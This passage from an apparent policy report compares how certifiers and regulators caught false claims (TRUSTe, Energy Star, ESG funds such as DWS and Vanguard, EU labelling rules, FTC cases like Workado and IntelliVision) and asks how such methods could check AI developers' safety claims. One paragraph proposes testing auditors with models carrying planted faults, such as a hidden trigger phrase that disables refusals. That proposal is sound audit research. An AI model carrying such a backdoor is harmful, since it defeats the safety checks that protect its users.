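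The FTC's later case concerned TRUSTe's own claim that it rechecked its members every year. According to the FTC (2015), TRUSTe failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. The agency also alleged that TRUSTe misrepresented itself as a non-profit. The Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014) reported that the company settled in November 2014 without admitting wrongdoing, paid $200,000 and agreed to file detailed reports on some of its practices. The payment came to less than $200 for each missed review, well below what some members paid for one year's seal. The settlement came eight years after Edelman's evidence began to circulate.

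Still, the FTC's approach would suit AI certifiers. The agency compared what TRUSTe promised with what TRUSTe did, without having to decide whether any website was safe. A certifier's records of its own visits are likewise much easier to check than the safety of a model. But this approach holds certifiers only to their own promises, so it would barely constrain one that promises little.

Edelman's method would also work for numerous AI products, such as chatbot apps, where a tester could run the same automated tests on hundreds of certified and uncertified products. There are too few frontier developers for it to work on them. Even with 924 certified sites, Edelman's result depended on 50 failures.

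### Energy Star and the gas-powered alarm clock

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested the Energy Star label by trying to cheat. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Energy ran the label together, and by then it was on more than 40,000 product models. *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how GAO investigators set up four fictitious manufacturers with little more than websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks and could download the logo before any of their products had been approved.

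The investigators then submitted 20 invented products. Energy Star approved 15, rejected two, and had not answered on the other three when the investigation ended. The approved products included a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator, and an air cleaner whose picture showed a space heater with a feather duster stuck to it. Officials told GAO that the clock had probably gone through an automated system, where nobody read the description because the energy figures looked plausible. Energy Star approved a computer monitor in 30 minutes. Real companies contacted two of the fictitious firms and asked to buy their products.

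Outside checks are apparently useful only if someone confirms that they took place. Energy Star required independent verification for only four of the 20 products, and both rejections were among those four. Staff rejected the two products after looking for evidence from the designated outside body and finding that it did not exist. For the air cleaner, staff asked whether it met the required safety standard and accepted an emailed "yes" without contacting the laboratory. Energy Star did not respond to the fourth application. It rejected none of the 16 products that needed no outside verification.

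These results show how easily a false application could get through, but they don't measure how many real manufacturers cheated. GAO chose the products to test the application process and did not test the scheme's later checks on products already in shops. Most applications may have come from honest companies, and competitors sometimes reported dishonest companies.

From January 2011, manufacturers could no longer certify their own products. A recognised laboratory had to test each product and a recognised certification body had to certify it before it could carry the ENERGY STAR label, according to EPA's *ENERGY STAR Products New Program Requirements*. GAO's investigation can't have been the only reason for the change, since the EPA had announced a plan for independent testing in December 2009, before GAO's report appeared. Certifiers also retest products after they go on sale. EPA's *Verification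 Testing of Products* sets the minimum at 5 to 20 percent of products, depending on the category, and the brand owner pays. The EPA can nominate up to half of the products for retesting, and the certifiers pick the rest at random.

In 2023, certifiers retested 1,218 ENERGY STAR models and the EPA disqualified 74, which it reported as a 94 percent compliance rate in *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* (2024). These figures don't give a clean estimate for the whole market, because the agency nominates some of the models for testing and some of the disqualified ones had failed in earlier years. Lamps, light fittings and decorative light strings made up 11 percent of the tests but 61 percent of the disqualifications. The agency responded by more closely overseeing light-bulb makers whose products often failed. It also publishes a list of disqualified products and searches online each year for sellers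 still using the logo on them, according to EPA's *Integrity Efforts for ENERGY STAR Products*. Few of those now checking AI developers' claims have a similar process for claims they no longer support.

Even a well-run label needs money and staff. The Trump administration tried to end Energy Star in 2025, but Congress then gave it about $33 million. By then the loss of staff had slowed the certification of new products, according to an advocate quoted in KIOS's *Energy Star has emerged stronger after Trump's EPA tried to end it* (2026). The Department of Energy has since become the lead agency under an agreement described in Mondaq's *DOE's Energy Star Takeover And Lawsuit Suggest Potential Shift*. *Supporters hopeful as DOE, EPA finalize Energy Star transition plan* (Freedman, 2026) reported that the department and the EPA had a final transition plan by September 2026. Shoppers can't tell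 from the Energy Star logo whether products are still being retested.

Energy Star's certifiers retest products "off the shelf", so a manufacturer cannot prepare a special sample. This would be easy to imitate for AI by testing a chatbot through ordinary paid accounts, without telling the developer which accounts belong to the testers. However, a chatbot may be updated weekly, unlike a refrigerator, and most safety properties are not a single physical quantity with an agreed test procedure, as energy use is.

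GAO's undercover method may be even more useful. Nobody knows what share of false claims AI auditors catch, but a regulator could estimate it by giving auditors models with planted faults, such as a hidden phrase that switches off the model's refusals. If auditors found 12 of 20 such faults, the catch rate would be 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 36 to 81 percent. Even this wide interval would be enough to distinguish a lax auditor from one that catches 90 percent. The result would be only a rough guide, because planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. A paperwork version, in which an invented company applies for a certificate, would cost less and would show whether the certifier does more than read forms.

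### Raters who disagree and investors who follow them

Environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings grade companies on matters such as emissions, treatment of workers and honesty in management. Investors use them much as customers might use safety ratings of AI developers. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared several leading agencies' ratings of the same companies. The agencies agreed with one another far less than credit rating agencies do.

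The study traced the disagreement to agencies covering different topics, measuring the same topic differently, and weighting topics differently in the total. Differences in measurement mattered most. For example, one agency might judge a company's treatment of workers by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits from employees. The choice of topics also mattered a good deal, but the weights made little difference. An agency's general opinion of a company also seemed to affect its scores on individual topics.

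An invented example shows why weights can matter so little. Suppose two raters grade an AI developer on testing and on its response to incidents. The first counts published test results and gives 80 for testing. The second counts outside testers with full access and gives 30. Both give 40 for incident response. The first rater weights the topics equally, for a total of 60. The second puts 70 percent of the weight on testing, for a total of 33, and would reach only 35 with equal weights. Publishing the weights, which raters often do to show transparency, would therefore do little to settle the disagreement. The raters would have to agree on what counts as evidence of testing.

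The disagreement among ESG rating agencies seems likely to carry over to AI almost unchanged, and scorecards of AI developers already disagree with one another. The level of agreement doesn't show whether ratings are accurate, since one rater may be right when others are wrong, and raters may agree because they all rely on the same company disclosures. The ESG study had no independent measure of a company's true merit, so it could not identify the most accurate agency.

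In *Do Investors Value Sustainability?*, Hartzmark and Sussman (2019) studied what happens when a rating suddenly becomes easy to see. In 2016 the research company Morningstar began to rate investment funds on sustainability, from one globe to five, according to the companies each fund held. Funds did not have to apply to be rated, and the announcement did not change what they owned. Any sudden shift in money between otherwise similar funds was therefore probably a response to the rating.

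Investors moved money into the five-globe funds and out of the one-globe funds, while the grades in between had much less effect. They seem to have reacted to the globes and largely ignored the more detailed scores Morningstar published alongside them. Participants in a related experiment expected funds with more globes to earn better returns, but Hartzmark and Sussman found no evidence that these funds did. Morningstar never claimed that the globes predicted returns, so the participants inferred something the label did not mean, much like visitors to sites with the TRUSTe seal.

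Encouragingly for AI, an unsolicited rating can cost the lowest-rated companies money without any legal power behind it. But the effect may not be the same size. Investors can switch between thousands of funds in minutes, but a business that has built its software around one developer's model faces months of work to change and has only a few alternatives. Consumers who use a free chatbot have no money to move. The ESG findings raise another concern, which is that if ratings depend heavily on who does the measuring, one agency's questionable choices can move a lot of money. Morningstar later took sustainability tags off many funds.

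### Do people trust AI more when it has a certificate?

In an early study, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed members of the public and then surveyed a larger group about AI in low-stakes and high-stakes uses. A label increased people's trust in the AI and their willingness to use it in both settings, and people wanted labels most where the stakes were high. The interviews suggest that labels can ease worries about privacy and data protection, but are less effective at easing doubts about how well the system performs.

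A later online experiment, *In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski et al., 2024), was less favourable to labels. It found that seals generally did not raise people's trust in an AI system, except among participants who already trusted the issuing body. Participants said they most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, although they understood this type least. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), which interviewed practitioners, likewise found that trust in an AI label depends on the credibility of the authority behind it. The practitioners disagreed on whether developers should be able to certify themselves.

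The two experiments may disagree partly because they tested different things. People who have just heard about a label and then say how they feel about it can easily guess what the researchers hope to find. People who see a seal in passing, next to an AI system they are judging, may not notice it or care about it, and this is closer to ordinary use. Participants in both experiments did not risk money, health or a child's safety on their answers, so the results are better evidence of first impressions than of what people would do.

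A bigger limitation is that these experiments do not test whether labels lead people to trust safer systems more than less safe ones. The researchers decide who sees a label, so the label carries no information about the system, and any increase in trust shows only that the label is persuasive. An experiment that tested this would vary both the system and the label. Some participants would use a system that makes few dangerous errors and others a worse one, and some in each group would see a certificate. If the certificate raised trust in the worse system as much as in the better one, and participants relied on it instead of their own judgement, it would be useful on the better system but harmful on the worse one.

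Such an experiment would still need a certifier with a realistic error rate, because the certificate's practical value depends on how often bad systems obtain it. Researchers could use the 50 and 80 percent reliability of the lax and strict audits described earlier and test whether participants notice the difference. TRUSTe's history suggests they might not. During years when sites with its seal were more likely to send junk mail or install spyware than sites without it, one client credited the seal with an increase in registrations, and hundreds of firms kept renewing.

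## Greenwashing enforcement in finance and consumer law

The FTC caught TRUSTe by comparing the yearly checks it promised with the checks it had made. Financial regulators have used the same method on fund managers that call themselves green or ethical, often in wording as vague as "built with safety in mind". These managers usually also publish a policy defining what they mean by such terms, and their staff leave records of what they did. Nobody can prove that a manager doesn't care about the environment, but a regulator can compare its claims, policy and records without judging how green it is.

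### DWS and the ESG Engine

DWS is a German fund manager majority-owned by Deutsche Bank. In December 2019 its American subsidiary paid an investment magazine to publish an interview with one of its executives, titled "When ESG is in your DNA". The title was too vague to disprove, but the executive also said that every investment team at DWS made investment decisions using the firm's "ESG Engine", a tool that graded thousands of companies from A to F. The firm's marketing reviewers had changed "every" to "most", but the magazine printed "every" and nobody at the firm noticed.

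The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises investment advisers, described a mismatch between a firm's stated policy and its practice in its order *In the Matter of DWS Investment Management Americas, Inc* (2023). The policy, published on the firm's website, required analysts to consider important environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters in their valuations, recommendations and research notes. Some senior portfolio managers had never heard of it or weren't sure that it applied to them. In 2018 and 2019 a single employee in Frankfurt occasionally checked whether analysts followed it. A larger team later sampled research notes written between January and November 2020 and found that only about 54 percent of those on shares and 21 percent of those on bonds mentioned ESG. The firm nevertheless left the policy online.

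Deutsche Bank's subsidiary DWS paid $19 million in September 2023 without admitting or denying the findings. It paid another $6 million in a separate matter over its anti-money-laundering controls, according to the SEC's *Deutsche Bank Subsidiary DWS to Pay $25 Million for Anti-Money Laundering Violations* (2023). The SEC had to show only negligence, not an intention to deceive.

DWS's *Statement following U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission Settlements* pointed out that the SEC had not found that staff ignored ESG factors, only that the firm lacked procedures to document consistently that they considered them. That is a fair reading, since staff can consider ESG factors without recording that they did. But it means the firm's claim was unsupported, which was enough for a penalty.

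The DWS case began with a whistleblower, Desiree Fixler, who joined the firm in 2020 as its head of sustainability and lost her job in March 2021. She went public that August and later lost her case in a Frankfurt labour court, according to Morningstar's *DWS and the Global Crackdown on Greenwashing*. In May 2022 about 50 German officials raided DWS and Deutsche Bank (Hetzner, 2022), and DWS's chief executive resigned the next day.

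Prosecutors then suspected that DWS had considered ESG factors in only a minority of its investments, contrary to its sales prospectuses. Their finding in April 2025 was narrower. According to the trade magazine IPE, they fined DWS €25 million for advertising between mid-2020 and January 2023 because its claims to be a "leader" in ESG and to have ESG in its "DNA" did not match reality. DWS accepted the fine, which it said was for a negligent offence, and conceded that its marketing had been "sometimes exuberant" (Claims Journal, 2025).

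The German prosecutors treated "leader" as a factual claim because the company was still reorganising itself to do what it advertised. American courts might well have called the word puffery.

### Vanguard and Active Super

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) has taken fund managers to court over promises to exclude certain companies from their funds. Such promises are easier to check than claims of "integration", because a fund either holds a company's securities or it does not.

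Vanguard's Australian arm launched an "Ethically Conscious" bond fund in August 2018. It said in a media release that an outside firm had screened all the fund's securities against ethical criteria, but in its formal product documents it said this only of securities issued by companies. In February 2021, about 74 percent of the fund by value was unscreened, mostly because the screens did not cover government debt and securitised loans. Some companies were also unscreened, because the outside firm generally researched only those listed on a stock exchange.

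The Responsible Investment Association Australasia, a private certifier to which Vanguard had applied for a certificate, noticed the main problem before the media release. On the assessment form, its assessor answered "no" to the question of whether the product documents accurately described the fund. The association estimated that the screens covered 15 to 16 percent of the fund. A Vanguard analyst replied that the figure was 48 percent, which was also wrong. The media release went out a week later.

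The certifier could only withhold its certificate, and it gave its assessment to Vanguard, not the public. The court saw no evidence that the warning had reached the Vanguard team in charge of the product documents. After its head of risk learned of the errors in February 2021, Vanguard halted trading in the fund's listed units, corrected the documents and reported itself to ASIC.

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Vanguard Investments Australia Ltd (No 2)* (2024), the judge found that Vanguard had issued a media release with reckless disregard for its accuracy. He did not call the product documents reckless, because the company had made an effort with them. He set the penalty at A$12.9 million, between the A$21.6 million ASIC had asked for and the maximum of A$11.25 million Vanguard had proposed. A few weeks earlier, ASIC had won A$11.3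 million from the pension manager Mercer (ASIC, 2024).

The judgment gives enough financial detail to estimate whether the false claim was profitable. Vanguard earned about A$1.03 million in revenue from the fund between its launch and the end of 2020, so the expected cost of a A$12.9 million penalty would exceed that revenue if the chance of incurring it were above roughly 8 percent. This comparison leaves out any gain to Vanguard's reputation, which the court accepted was real but nobody could measure, and the cost of running the fund, on which Vanguard lost money every year.

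Active Super, a pension fund for local government workers, told its members that it had eliminated gambling, coal mining and oil tar sands from its investments. After the invasion of Ukraine, it added Russia to that list. But it held shares in companies such as the casino operator SkyCity, Whitehaven Coal, Shell and Gazprom, according to ASIC's *Active Super ordered to pay $10.5 million penalty* (2025).

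The fund kept a list of forbidden companies that its investment managers could not buy directly, but it also invested through pooled funds that held them. It had once offset these indirect holdings by betting against the same shares, but had mostly stopped. From May 2021, its investment committee received papers listing its exposure to forbidden companies.

Active Super fought the case, arguing that selling lottery tickets was not "gambling" as a reasonable person would understand the word. It also argued that some of its statements were guiding principles, not strict rules, although its material said there was "No Way" it would make such investments. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v LGSS Pty Ltd (No 3)* (2025), the Federal Court of Australia judge called many of these arguments "contrived" and set the penalty at A$10.5 million. ASIC had sought A$13.5 million, and the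 fund's trustee had proposed A$2.456 million. The trustee's insurer covered the penalty, which surely weakened its effect on the people responsible.

| Case | Period of the claims | How the mismatch came to light | Time from then to penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWS, United States | August 2018 to late 2021 | Whistleblower, August 2021 | 2 years 1 month | $19m |
| DWS, Germany | Mid-2020 to January 2023 | The same whistleblower | 3 years 8 months | €25m |
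| Vanguard | August 2018 to February 2021 | The company reported itself, February 2021 | 3 years 7 months | A$12.9m |
| Active Super | February 2021 to June 2023 | ASIC investigation, from early 2023 | About 2 years | A$10.5m |

In each company, some staff had documents showing the mismatch long before a regulator did. Outsiders had little chance of finding it. The judge in the Active Super case said a member would have had to be "pretty diligent" to do so. The fund received 14 complaints, including objections to its undisclosed exposure to restricted companies, but the judge did not regard them as "red flags".

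Vanguard and Active Super corrected or removed their own statements well before the penalties, but the claims remained online elsewhere. An interview in which a Vanguard manager made the misleading claims was still on YouTube in April 2024, more than three years after the correction. Active Super's chief executive had made similar claims in a magazine article that was still online on the day of the penalty, because the trustee did not control the magazine. The court therefore ordered both companies to post a prominent notice of their misconduct on their websites, Vanguard for 12 months and Active Super for six. Active Super also had to email the notice to its members.

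### Rules for words in a fund's name

Court cases take years and deal with one company at a time. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's financial regulators, instead set conditions for using certain words in fund names. Amzallag, Brouwer and colleagues (2025), in *Fund names ESG related changes and their impact on investment flows*, counted 1,834 EU funds that added an ESG term to their names between 2018 and 2024. Funds had a financial incentive to do this, since those that added an ESG term attracted 9 percent more inflows and those that added an environmental term attracted 16 percent more, according to ESMA (2026).

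ESMA published its guidelines in May 2024 and gave existing funds a year to comply. ESMA (2025) sets out the conditions, which become stricter with the strength of the word:

| Words in the name | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Transition, social or governance words | At least 80% of investments serve the fund's stated environmental or social aims; no tobacco, controversial weapons or companies that violate international standards of conduct |
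| Environmental or impact words, including "ESG" | All of the above, and no companies with more than set shares of revenue from fossil fuels |
| "Sustainable" and similar words | All of the above, and at least 50% in sustainable investments |

A fund with an environmental word in its name should not hold a company that gets 1 percent or more of its revenue from coal, 10 percent or more from oil, or 50 percent or more from gas. Although these limits are precise, managers still have to work out which companies reach them, and their lists can differ.

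ESMA studied the notices that the 25 largest managers had sent to shareholders about the guidelines. Of the 924 funds in these notices, 600 changed their names and 530 changed their investment policies, and some did both. Of the renamed funds, 61 percent dropped every ESG term and 21 percent moved to a weaker one, typically from "Sustainable" to "ESG". Of the funds that changed their policies, 475 added exclusions, mostly of fossil fuels.

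In a wider sample of about 4,000 funds with ESG terms in their names, about 3,300 still used such terms by the third quarter of 2025. Funds with sustainability or environmental words in their names had held €17 billion in fossil fuel companies over the limits. Renaming alone reduced this to €6 billion. It made the labels more accurate but did nothing for the environment, because it involved no sale of holdings.

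Funds that kept their ESG terms have cut their holdings over the limits by 40 percent since ESMA published the guidelines. The guidelines probably didn't cause the whole drop, because EU funds in general were selling such holdings over the same period, and the funds that kept their names were presumably those that found it easiest to comply. ESMA was also judging its own policy. Still, hundreds of funds from the largest managers alone changed their names or policies within about a year, whereas ASIC did not win its third greenwashing court case until March 2025.

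Almost half of the funds that dropped every ESG term switched to "Screened", "Select", "Committed", "Scored" or "Advanced", which the guidelines do not cover. ESMA is monitoring these new words and says they could be a problem if they are meant to signal the same qualities. AI developers would respond the same way to any list of controlled words, and might replace "safe" with "trusted" or "guarded" within a few months.

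The United Kingdom combines a general rule with a small set of official labels. Since 31 May 2024, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has required every firm it authorises to ensure that its sustainability claims are fair, clear and not misleading, and match the actual characteristics of the product or service. This makes the comparison in the DWS case a continuing duty for firms. The FCA's guidance adds that firms should be able to support their claims with evidence.

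Fund managers may also use one of four labels: "Sustainability Focus", "Sustainability Improvers", "Sustainability Impact" and "Sustainability Mixed Goals". At least 70 percent of a labelled fund's assets must follow its sustainability objective, and the manager must measure them against a robust, evidence-based standard. A fund sold to the public without a label cannot have "sustainable" or "impact" in its name.

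The manager of a labelled fund decides that it qualifies and notifies the FCA, which does not certify it. The person who independently assesses the standard can be a member of the manager's own staff. The FCA reviews the prospectuses of funds it authorises, so it has a chance to object. A similar scheme for AI without that review would come close to letting developers award themselves a safety label.

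### Rules for labels and raters

Directive (EU) 2024/825 covers labels across consumer goods and services, and national laws implementing it have had to apply since 27 September 2026. It adds several practices to the EU's list of those that are always unfair, so an authority does not have to show that a particular consumer was misled. One is displaying a sustainability label, such as a company's own green leaf, that is neither based on a certification scheme nor established by a public authority.

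The directive defines a certification scheme as one in which a third party verifies that a product, process or business meets certain requirements. The scheme must publish its terms and requirements, and must also satisfy four conditions:

- It is open, on transparent, fair and non-discriminatory terms, to every trader willing and able to comply.
- Its owner develops the requirements in consultation with relevant experts and stakeholders.
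- It has procedures for dealing with non-compliance, including suspending or withdrawing a trader's right to use the label.
- A third party monitors compliance by an objective procedure, and recognised standards establish that this party is competent and independent of both the scheme's owner and the trader.

TRUSTe would have failed the last condition, because it both owned the seal and checked the websites that used it. The third condition would not have helped much by itself, because TRUSTe could revoke seals but almost never did, and the directive does not set how often a scheme must use its powers. The directive also sets no minimum difficulty, so a scheme could satisfy all four conditions with requirements that nearly every applicant already meets.

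The directive also bars traders from calling a product "eco-friendly" or similar without being able to show recognised excellent environmental performance, presenting a feature that the law requires of all similar products as a special merit, or claiming that a product is climate-neutral because the company has paid to offset its emissions. Promises about future environmental performance need a detailed, public and realistic plan with measurable targets and deadlines. An independent expert must regularly verify progress and make the findings available to consumers.

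A second proposal, the Green Claims Directive, would have gone further by requiring companies to gather scientific evidence for explicit environmental claims and have an accredited verifier approve them before publication. The European Commission proposed it in March 2023, after a study for the Commission found that 53 percent of a sample of environmental claims were vague, misleading or unfounded and 40 percent had no supporting evidence. In June 2025, days before the planned final round of negotiations, the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal, and Italy dropped its support. The talks stopped, and the proposal has not become law. Under EU law, labels are therefore checked before products go on sale, at least in principle, but most other green claims are checked only afterwards.

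The EU has also begun to regulate the firms that rate companies on ESG. Regulation (EU) 2024/3005, which has applied since July 2026, requires them to get ESMA's authorisation to operate in the EU, with a transition period for firms already in business. They must publish information about their methods and data, and they cannot also sell consulting. The regulation forbids public authorities to interfere with the content of ratings or the methods behind them. It should therefore reduce conflicts of interest without making the raters agree. Most of their disagreement comes from measuring the same thing differently, so the published methods will let users who study them find out why two ratings differ.

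### Silence, cost and political support

After the DWS penalty, The D&O Diary's *Deutsche Bank Unit Hit with SEC Penalties Over ESG Claims* (2023) observed that the SEC had targeted companies that presented themselves as active on ESG, rather than those doing the least about it. A manager that never mentions the environment does not risk such a penalty, so enforcement might lead companies to keep quiet about genuine merits, as Lyon and Maxwell's model predicts for some well-regarded firms.

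ESMA's figures allow a partial test of whether silence harmed investors. It did little harm if the funds that dropped their ESG terms were mostly those whose names had exaggerated their ESG credentials. The funds with the largest holdings over the fossil fuel limits were the most likely to change their names, and each extra percentage point of such holdings raised the probability by about 1.8 percentage points.

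But funds whose managers were headquartered in the United States were about twice as likely to change their names as other funds with comparable holdings. ESMA made this comparison to test whether hostility to ESG in American politics influenced the changes. If so, some managers used the guidelines as an occasion to drop accurate terms from fund names and avoid trouble at home. The study cannot show how many did this, because it did not check every renamed fund against all the conditions for its old name.

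Costs are harder to weigh. A rule that requires evidence before publication costs honest companies money too, and a small firm pays proportionately more for a verifier than a large one. This objection is weaker against comparing a company's statements with its records, since DWS could have avoided its American case by deleting a web page, correcting one word in an interview, or doing what its policy said. Investigations have costs as well. *DWS was not the only one to lay it on too thick*, an opinion piece in the German financial newspaper Börsen-Zeitung, accepted that DWS deserved a large fine but criticized the prosecutors' methods as excessive. It is hard to believe that it took 50 officials and almost three years to establish that a company had exaggerated in its advertisements.

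There have also been few cases, and governments lose interest. By March 2025, ASIC had won three greenwashing cases in court and issued nine infringement notices. The notices carry small fines, and Vanguard paid less than A$40,000 for three of them over another fund. The SEC disbanded its Climate and ESG Task Force in 2024, a year after the DWS penalty. Active Super's lawyers argued for a lower penalty on the grounds that earlier cases had already deterred other companies. The judge rejected this argument, as well as ASIC's argument that greenwashing deserved especially high penalties.

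A single case may have effects beyond the product concerned. After finding the problem with its bond fund, Vanguard reviewed its other screened funds, found a false statement about tobacco in one of them and reported that too. This shows only that one company under investigation became more careful. Rules such as ESMA's depend less on a regulator's willingness to litigate, because most managers complied without any case against them. Such rules still depend on political support, as the fate of the Green Claims Directive shows.

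### Applying these methods to "responsible AI"

Regulators could apply the comparison that worked against DWS to AI developers with little change. Suppose a developer claims that responsibility is in its DNA and publishes a safety framework under which a named committee signs off every model before release. If a regulator asks for the sign-offs on the last 20 releases and finds only 11, it can penalise the claim about the framework without deciding whether any model is dangerous. This works only for developers that publish definite commitments, and the regulator needs either legal power to demand the records or an insider willing to disclose them. Fixler's experience suggests that few insiders will do this unless the law protects them well.

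The Australian approach, in which a regulator compares a list of exclusions with actual holdings, would suit some promises about use. If a developer says it does not sell to weapons makers or train on children's conversations, its contracts or data records could disprove the claim. A promise that a model will not help with weapons is harder to check this way because there is no list of everything the model might say. Active Super's direct purchases mostly followed its rules, but its indirect purchases through pooled funds did not. Similarly, a developer could apply its safeguards in its own app while business customers use the same model without them.

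Fund-name rules depend on standard measures and public data that AI mostly lacks. ESMA could set its limits in percentages of revenue because companies report revenue, and it could check compliance because databases record what each fund holds and campaigners list the companies involved in fossil fuels. AI safety has no comparable unit, and no public record shows which tests each model has undergone. A regulator could not sensibly require a model to be 80 percent safe before it can be called safe, but it could define phrases about process. For example, "independently tested" might require an outside tester who had a stated minimum of access and time, and whom the developer could not stop from publishing. This would leave "safe" and "responsible" undefined, but would give customers a useful phrase to look for.

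The directive's conditions for certification schemes would be the easiest part to copy because they concern how a scheme operates, not the merit it certifies. A government could require any AI safety seal to have public requirements, independent monitoring and a withdrawal procedure before anyone had agreed on how to measure safety. The directive itself might already cover some seals. Its definition of a sustainability label includes social characteristics, and its preamble mentions equal treatment as an example. It could therefore arguably cover an "unbiased AI" badge shown to European consumers, although its drafters were thinking mainly of the environment and working conditions.

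The rule on future promises would also transfer well to AI. When OpenAI promised 20 percent of its computing power to a safety team, a similar rule would have required a public plan with dates and amounts, and an outside expert to report whether the team was getting its share. The rule on generic claims has no counterpart yet. A trader can call a product "eco-friendly" if it has earned a recognised mark of excellent environmental performance, such as the EU Ecolabel, but no equivalent mark would entitle a developer to call its model "safe".

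## Lawsuits and regulators' cases over AI claims

American law does not define a "safe" AI model, so regulators rely on the advertising rule that lets them ask companies for evidence to support their claims. They have applied it to AI companies since 2024, mostly to smaller firms that exaggerated what their software could do. In 2026, state attorneys general began using similar laws to challenge OpenAI's statements about safety.

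### The evidence rule

The FTC (1984) explained in a policy statement on advertising that a company making an objective claim also implies that it has a "reasonable basis" for the claim, and that customers would rely on the claim less if they knew it had none. A company without that basis therefore breaks the law by publishing the claim, even if the claim is later proved true. In practice, the agency often drops cases where the claim proves true, because it has limited resources and its aim is truthful advertising.

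The amount of evidence needed to support a claim depends on the type of claim, the product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of gathering evidence, and the amount experts in the field consider reasonable. Suppose a developer claims that its model gives no useful help with nerve agents. A mistake could kill many people, and a large developer can easily afford tests, so the first five factors point to a demanding standard. The sixth gives little guidance, because experts haven't agreed on how much testing such a claim needs.

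A company that mentions its evidence must have at least the evidence it mentions. An advertisement that calls a model "independently tested" therefore needs independent tests, however good the company's own tests are. For safety features, the FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* requires scientific evidence from qualified people, using methods that their profession generally accepts as accurate. It cites cases about add-on car brakes, which engineers know how to test, but no profession has an accepted method for showing that a model will never do something. Read strictly, the standard would let a developer publish what it tested and what it found, but not make that broader claim.

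The 1984 policy also says that approval from an industry's self-regulation body does not automatically protect a company, so a safety badge would not settle a case against an AI developer. The policy ended the FTC's practice of sending the same demand for evidence to a whole industry, because these "rounds" cost a lot and achieved little. The agency now asks companies one at a time and in private. With only a handful of frontier AI developers, a round would cost much less and would let the agency compare the evidence behind similar claims.

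### Workado, step by step

The case over Workado's AI detector is a simple example of how the rule applies. The company advertised that the tool could tell "with 98.3% accuracy" whether a person or an AI program wrote a text, and named ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard among the programs it could recognise. The claim was plainly objective, so the FTC could start by examining the evidence for it.

According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, Workado had not built or tested the model behind its tool. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and published its test results. The 98.3 percent figure came from their test on academic text. Workado sold the tool mainly for checking marketing copy, and nobody had tested it on text from Claude, Bard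 or GPT-4.

The students had also tested the model on non-academic text. Its best accuracy on a mixture of human and AI writing was 74.5 percent, and it recognised only 53.2 percent of the AI-written texts. The FTC compared this to a coin toss, which is a little unfair. If both figures came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model would have recognised about 96 percent of the human ones (2 × 74.5 − 53.2), so it would rarely have mislabelled human writing as AI. Either way, the evidence that Workado relied on contradicted its advertisement.

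The FTC charged that Workado's claim was "false or misleading, or was not substantiated", so it did not have to choose between the two. Its order became final in August 2025. According to the FTC's announcement, Workado may not make claims about how well its detectors work without competent and reliable evidence, and must keep that evidence, email its customers about the settlement and file compliance reports. The proposed terms in the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) would also require the company to post a description of the supporting evidence on the product's web page within a day of making a claim. If every AI developer had to do this, outsiders could at least see which claims had no supporting evidence.

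None of the order's listed provisions requires Workado to pay anything, although it had charged some customers $49 a month. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, only for later violating an order. In the earlier calculation of when a false claim is profitable, the expected loss from a first offence would therefore be close to zero, apart from legal costs and embarrassment.

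### Claims about bias, weapons and errors

Workado and DoNotPay both exaggerated ordinary capabilities. DoNotPay advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human lawyer, and paid $193,000 to settle with the FTC. Customers of such products lose money or time. Claims about safety and fairness can lead to worse harm, often to people who never saw the advertisement. Three cases from late 2024 show how the evidence rule applies to safety and fairness claims.

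IntelliVision sold facial recognition software for home security systems. From late 2018 to early 2024, it advertised that the software had "zero gender or racial bias", which it said it had achieved by training on "millions of faces". The FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp* alleges that the company had trained on images of about 100,000 people, and then used technology to create variants of those images. IntelliVision had submitted its software to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, whose published tests from 2019, 2022 and 2023 showed that the software's error rates varied with people's sex and region of birth. Public evidence against the claim of zero bias therefore existed for most of the time the company was making it.

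"Bias" has several meanings, which might have given IntelliVision a defence. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, supported the case but declined to define the word. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), he reasoned that IntelliVision could have specified a meaning and did not, so it had to support every reasonable meaning that a customer might give the claim. Researchers have shown that when the trait being predicted is more common in one group than another, an imperfect system cannot have both equal error rates and equally reliable positive results for the two groups. Under Ferguson's approach, a developer that says "unbiased" without explaining it will therefore often be claiming something impossible.

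It is less clear whether the approach works for the word "safe". A court may decide that "zero bias" is a factual claim and "built with safety in mind" is puffery, which would give the vaguer statement more legal protection.

The order against IntelliVision bars it from making claims about accuracy or lack of bias without competent and reliable testing. The FTC says each violation of a final order could cost up to $51,744.

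Evolv sold AI-powered weapons scanners that were used in more than 800 American schools. The FTC alleged that the company falsely advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons while ignoring harmless items, and would cut labour costs by 70 percent compared with metal detectors. In October 2022 a student brought a seven-inch knife past a scanner and used it to stab another student. The school then raised the scanner's sensitivity, after which it had a "50% false alarm rate".

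A scanner can be set to catch more weapons, but it will then raise more false alarms. A seller can therefore truthfully quote a high detection rate from one setting and a low false-alarm rate from another, so customers need both rates from the same setting. Likewise, a developer that reports how many dangerous requests its chatbot refuses should also report how many harmless ones it refuses.

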